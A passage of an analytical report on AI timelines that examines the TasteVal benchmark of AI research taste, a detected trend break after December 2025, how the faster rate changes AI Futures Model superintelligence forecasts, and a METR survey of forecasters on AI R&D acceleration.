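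In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks that many people were correcting for earlier evidence they had neglected, in which case METR's report accounts for less of the change in their forecasts.

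### Measuring how well AI chooses experiments

In the AI Futures Model, progress after AI has automated coding depends strongly on research taste, the ability to choose research directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. The forecasters had set the growth rate of research taste by judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model.

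Jaffe and Sherburn separated taste from programming skill by dividing the work between two AI models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 GPU. They tested 20 AI models, usually six times per task, and recruited 24 human experts who worked under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

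The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the experts need to reach a given score divided by the computing time a model needs to reach the same score. If the experts take 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Jaffe and Sherburn then searched for a break in the trend of leading models. They ran a Chow test at every release date with at least three models on each side. Much as Hansen did for GDP growth, they compared the largest statistic with results from 3,000 simulated series that had no break. Fewer than one in 1,000 of those series produced a statistic as large.

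The estimated break is on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months afterwards (1.7 to 5.0). The slope ratio is 4.7, much larger than the ratios of about two in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The earlier rate is very uncertain because only six of the 17 models in the fit came out before GPT-5.2.

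When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break stayed on that date in 48% of cases. In the others, it usually moved to a nearby release, most often GPT-5.4. Their interval for the new doubling time accounts for this uncertainty about the date. Treating the date as known would have narrowed the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

They also varied the analysis in many ways, such as comparing every model directly with the experts or making the two lines meet. The median estimate of the new doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The evidence for a break was weakest when they left out the two newest models, but 82% of the resamples still showed one. These checks make it unlikely that one choice of method created the break, but they all use the same eight tasks, and none tests a break against a smooth curve.

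### A second measure without a clear break

The performance multiplier scores the same runs by the quality of the final result, ignoring how quickly the model reached it. It is 0 for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the best expert's. The multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8). The test statistic for a break was again largest on 11 December 2025, but 12% of series simulated without a break produced one as large, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line.

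| | GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (30 months) | GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 (under 11 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | up about 10-fold | up about 8-fold |
| Performance multiplier | up about 3.2-fold | up about 1.6-fold |

The two measures can both be right. Scores on a research problem often rise quickly at first and then flatten out, so late in a run a slightly better result can take many more hours of computing. Opus 5.5's final results were 14% better than the experts' by the performance measure, but it matched theirs in less than half the computing time. As models approach and pass the experts, a steady rise in quality may therefore produce a much faster rise in the compute multiplier.

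The compute multiplier is the more suitable input for the AI Futures Model, because the model treats better taste as equivalent to more computing power for experiments. Someone forecasting the quality of AI research would have much weaker grounds for assuming a break. But the 12% figure doesn't show that quality grew at a constant rate, because with so few models the test could easily miss a moderate change.

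### Putting the new rate into the model

The AI Futures Model relates taste to general capability instead of to calendar time, so Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the break search using each model's ECI score instead of its release date. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and has doubled every 4.6 points since (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). The slope against ECI is now 3.4 times as steep, so most of the break came from faster growth in taste per point of capability. Faster growth in ECI itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4.

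They then replaced the judged rate in the model with the measured one. They used the distributions Kokotajlo chose in August, which imply one doubling of taste about every 8 points. This avoids counting the same evidence twice, because early TasteVal results had led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast taste improves, but Kokotajlo had left his unchanged.

| Result of 10,000 simulations | Judged rate (about 8 points) | Measured rate (4.6 points) |
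|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In a taste-only singularity, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the last, without more computing power or better coding. This happens if taste improves quickly enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find, so a moderate change in how quickly it improves can determine whether a simulated future speeds up or slows down.

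The data make the judged rate look less arbitrary. Kokotajlo's 8 points is close to 8.5, the geometric mean of the two measured rates (15.7 and 4.6), so it is about halfway between the slow and fast regimes on a log scale. It is also inside the 95% interval for the fast regime, so the benchmark favours a faster rate but doesn't rule out the judged one. The 88% relies on the central estimate of 4.6.

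Jaffe and Sherburn also used their rate in Cunningham and colleagues' model of when progress in algorithms becomes self-sustaining. With AI directing all experiments and no spending on human researchers, progress became self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress became self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

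### If the faster rate doesn't last

Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, and list the continuation of the new rate as an assumption. The compute multiplier has doubled about three times since December 2025. At 4.6 ECI points per doubling, that is about 14 points, roughly what leading models have recently gained in a year. The new median date of 2028.9 is two more years away, which means at least 28 more points if the index doesn't slow down. The model therefore extends the rate over at least twice the range on which Jaffe and Sherburn measured it.

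The simplest way to allow for a change is to mix the two sets of simulations. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to the measured rate and a 30% chance to the earlier judged rate, the chance of a taste-only singularity is

$$0.7 \times 88\% + 0.3 \times 51\% \approx 77\%.$$

| Chance of the judged rate | Taste-only singularity | Superintelligence before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 69% |
| 10% | 84% | 67% |
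| 30% | 77% | 62% |
| 50% | 70% | 58% |
| 100% | 51% | 46% |

One can average probabilities in this way but not medians. To find the mixture's median date, which must lie between 2028.9 and 2030.5, the forecaster would have to pool the simulated dates.

The 30% is an illustration. It is close to the 26% chance of a break within three years at the processor record's rate of one break per decade. However, a break in taste could also be another speed-up. The result also depends on the alternative rate. A return to the measured rate from before December 2025, about half the judged rate, would put the chance of a singularity in those futures below 51%. Even if that chance were zero, the mixture would still give 62%.

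The mixture also assumes that each future has one rate throughout. If the fast rate lasted another year and then ended, the simulated company would keep the taste it had gained and might already have automated much of its research. If the later rate is the judged one, adding a hazard for the slowdown should therefore usually give a result between those of the two single-rate cases.

There are some reasons to expect a slowdown. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on, and this part of taste may improve more slowly. The tasks also give quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' compute multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values. This suggests that the benchmark overstates how good the models are. Because the two drops were similar, they give no sign that it also overstates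 how fast models improve.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with new ideas. In 540 final submissions, they found combinations and modifications of known methods but no inventions. They suggest that progress may slow if it comes to require more original ideas. However, they found no inventions in the experts' submissions either. The tasks may not need them, in which case the result is little evidence of whether AI could invent something when a problem required it.

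There are also reasons to expect faster growth. Companies may not yet be training their models specifically for this skill. Researchers can run many experiments at once in real projects, and AI may learn to exploit this faster than the single-GPU tests show. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Giving an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, more thinking time raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38, though the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement.

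### Asking forecasters for the probability

One can also ask people directly how likely a break is. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) did this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot study of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site.

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That requires three times the earlier pace on average. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

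These answers can't be converted directly into a yearly hazard, because the whole two-year period has to end before 2029. A pace exactly three times the old one would have to begin by January 2027. If the old pace continued until January 2028, the next year would have to bring five years' worth of progress. So a forecaster could expect a threefold speed-up in 2028 and still answer no.

METR also asked for the probability under various conditions. On the assumption that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median was 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This condition removed most of the gap between the groups, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates. Assuming success on day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's estimates, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

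The groups agreed less when the condition was that a panel of experts had concluded that AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, the experts thought a threefold speed-up was more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The groups disagreed most about the consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold speed-up didn't close that gap.

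These medians are fragile because they come from only 18 participants. On several questions, individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have interpreted the definition of a threefold speed-up differently. The experts weren't a representative sample of AI researchers, and all the answers date from 2025 or earlier, before the break that TasteVal found. The condition about month-long projects may soon be testable. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon of one working week would grow to one working month around mid-2027, although METR's tasks are less open-ended than the projects in the question.
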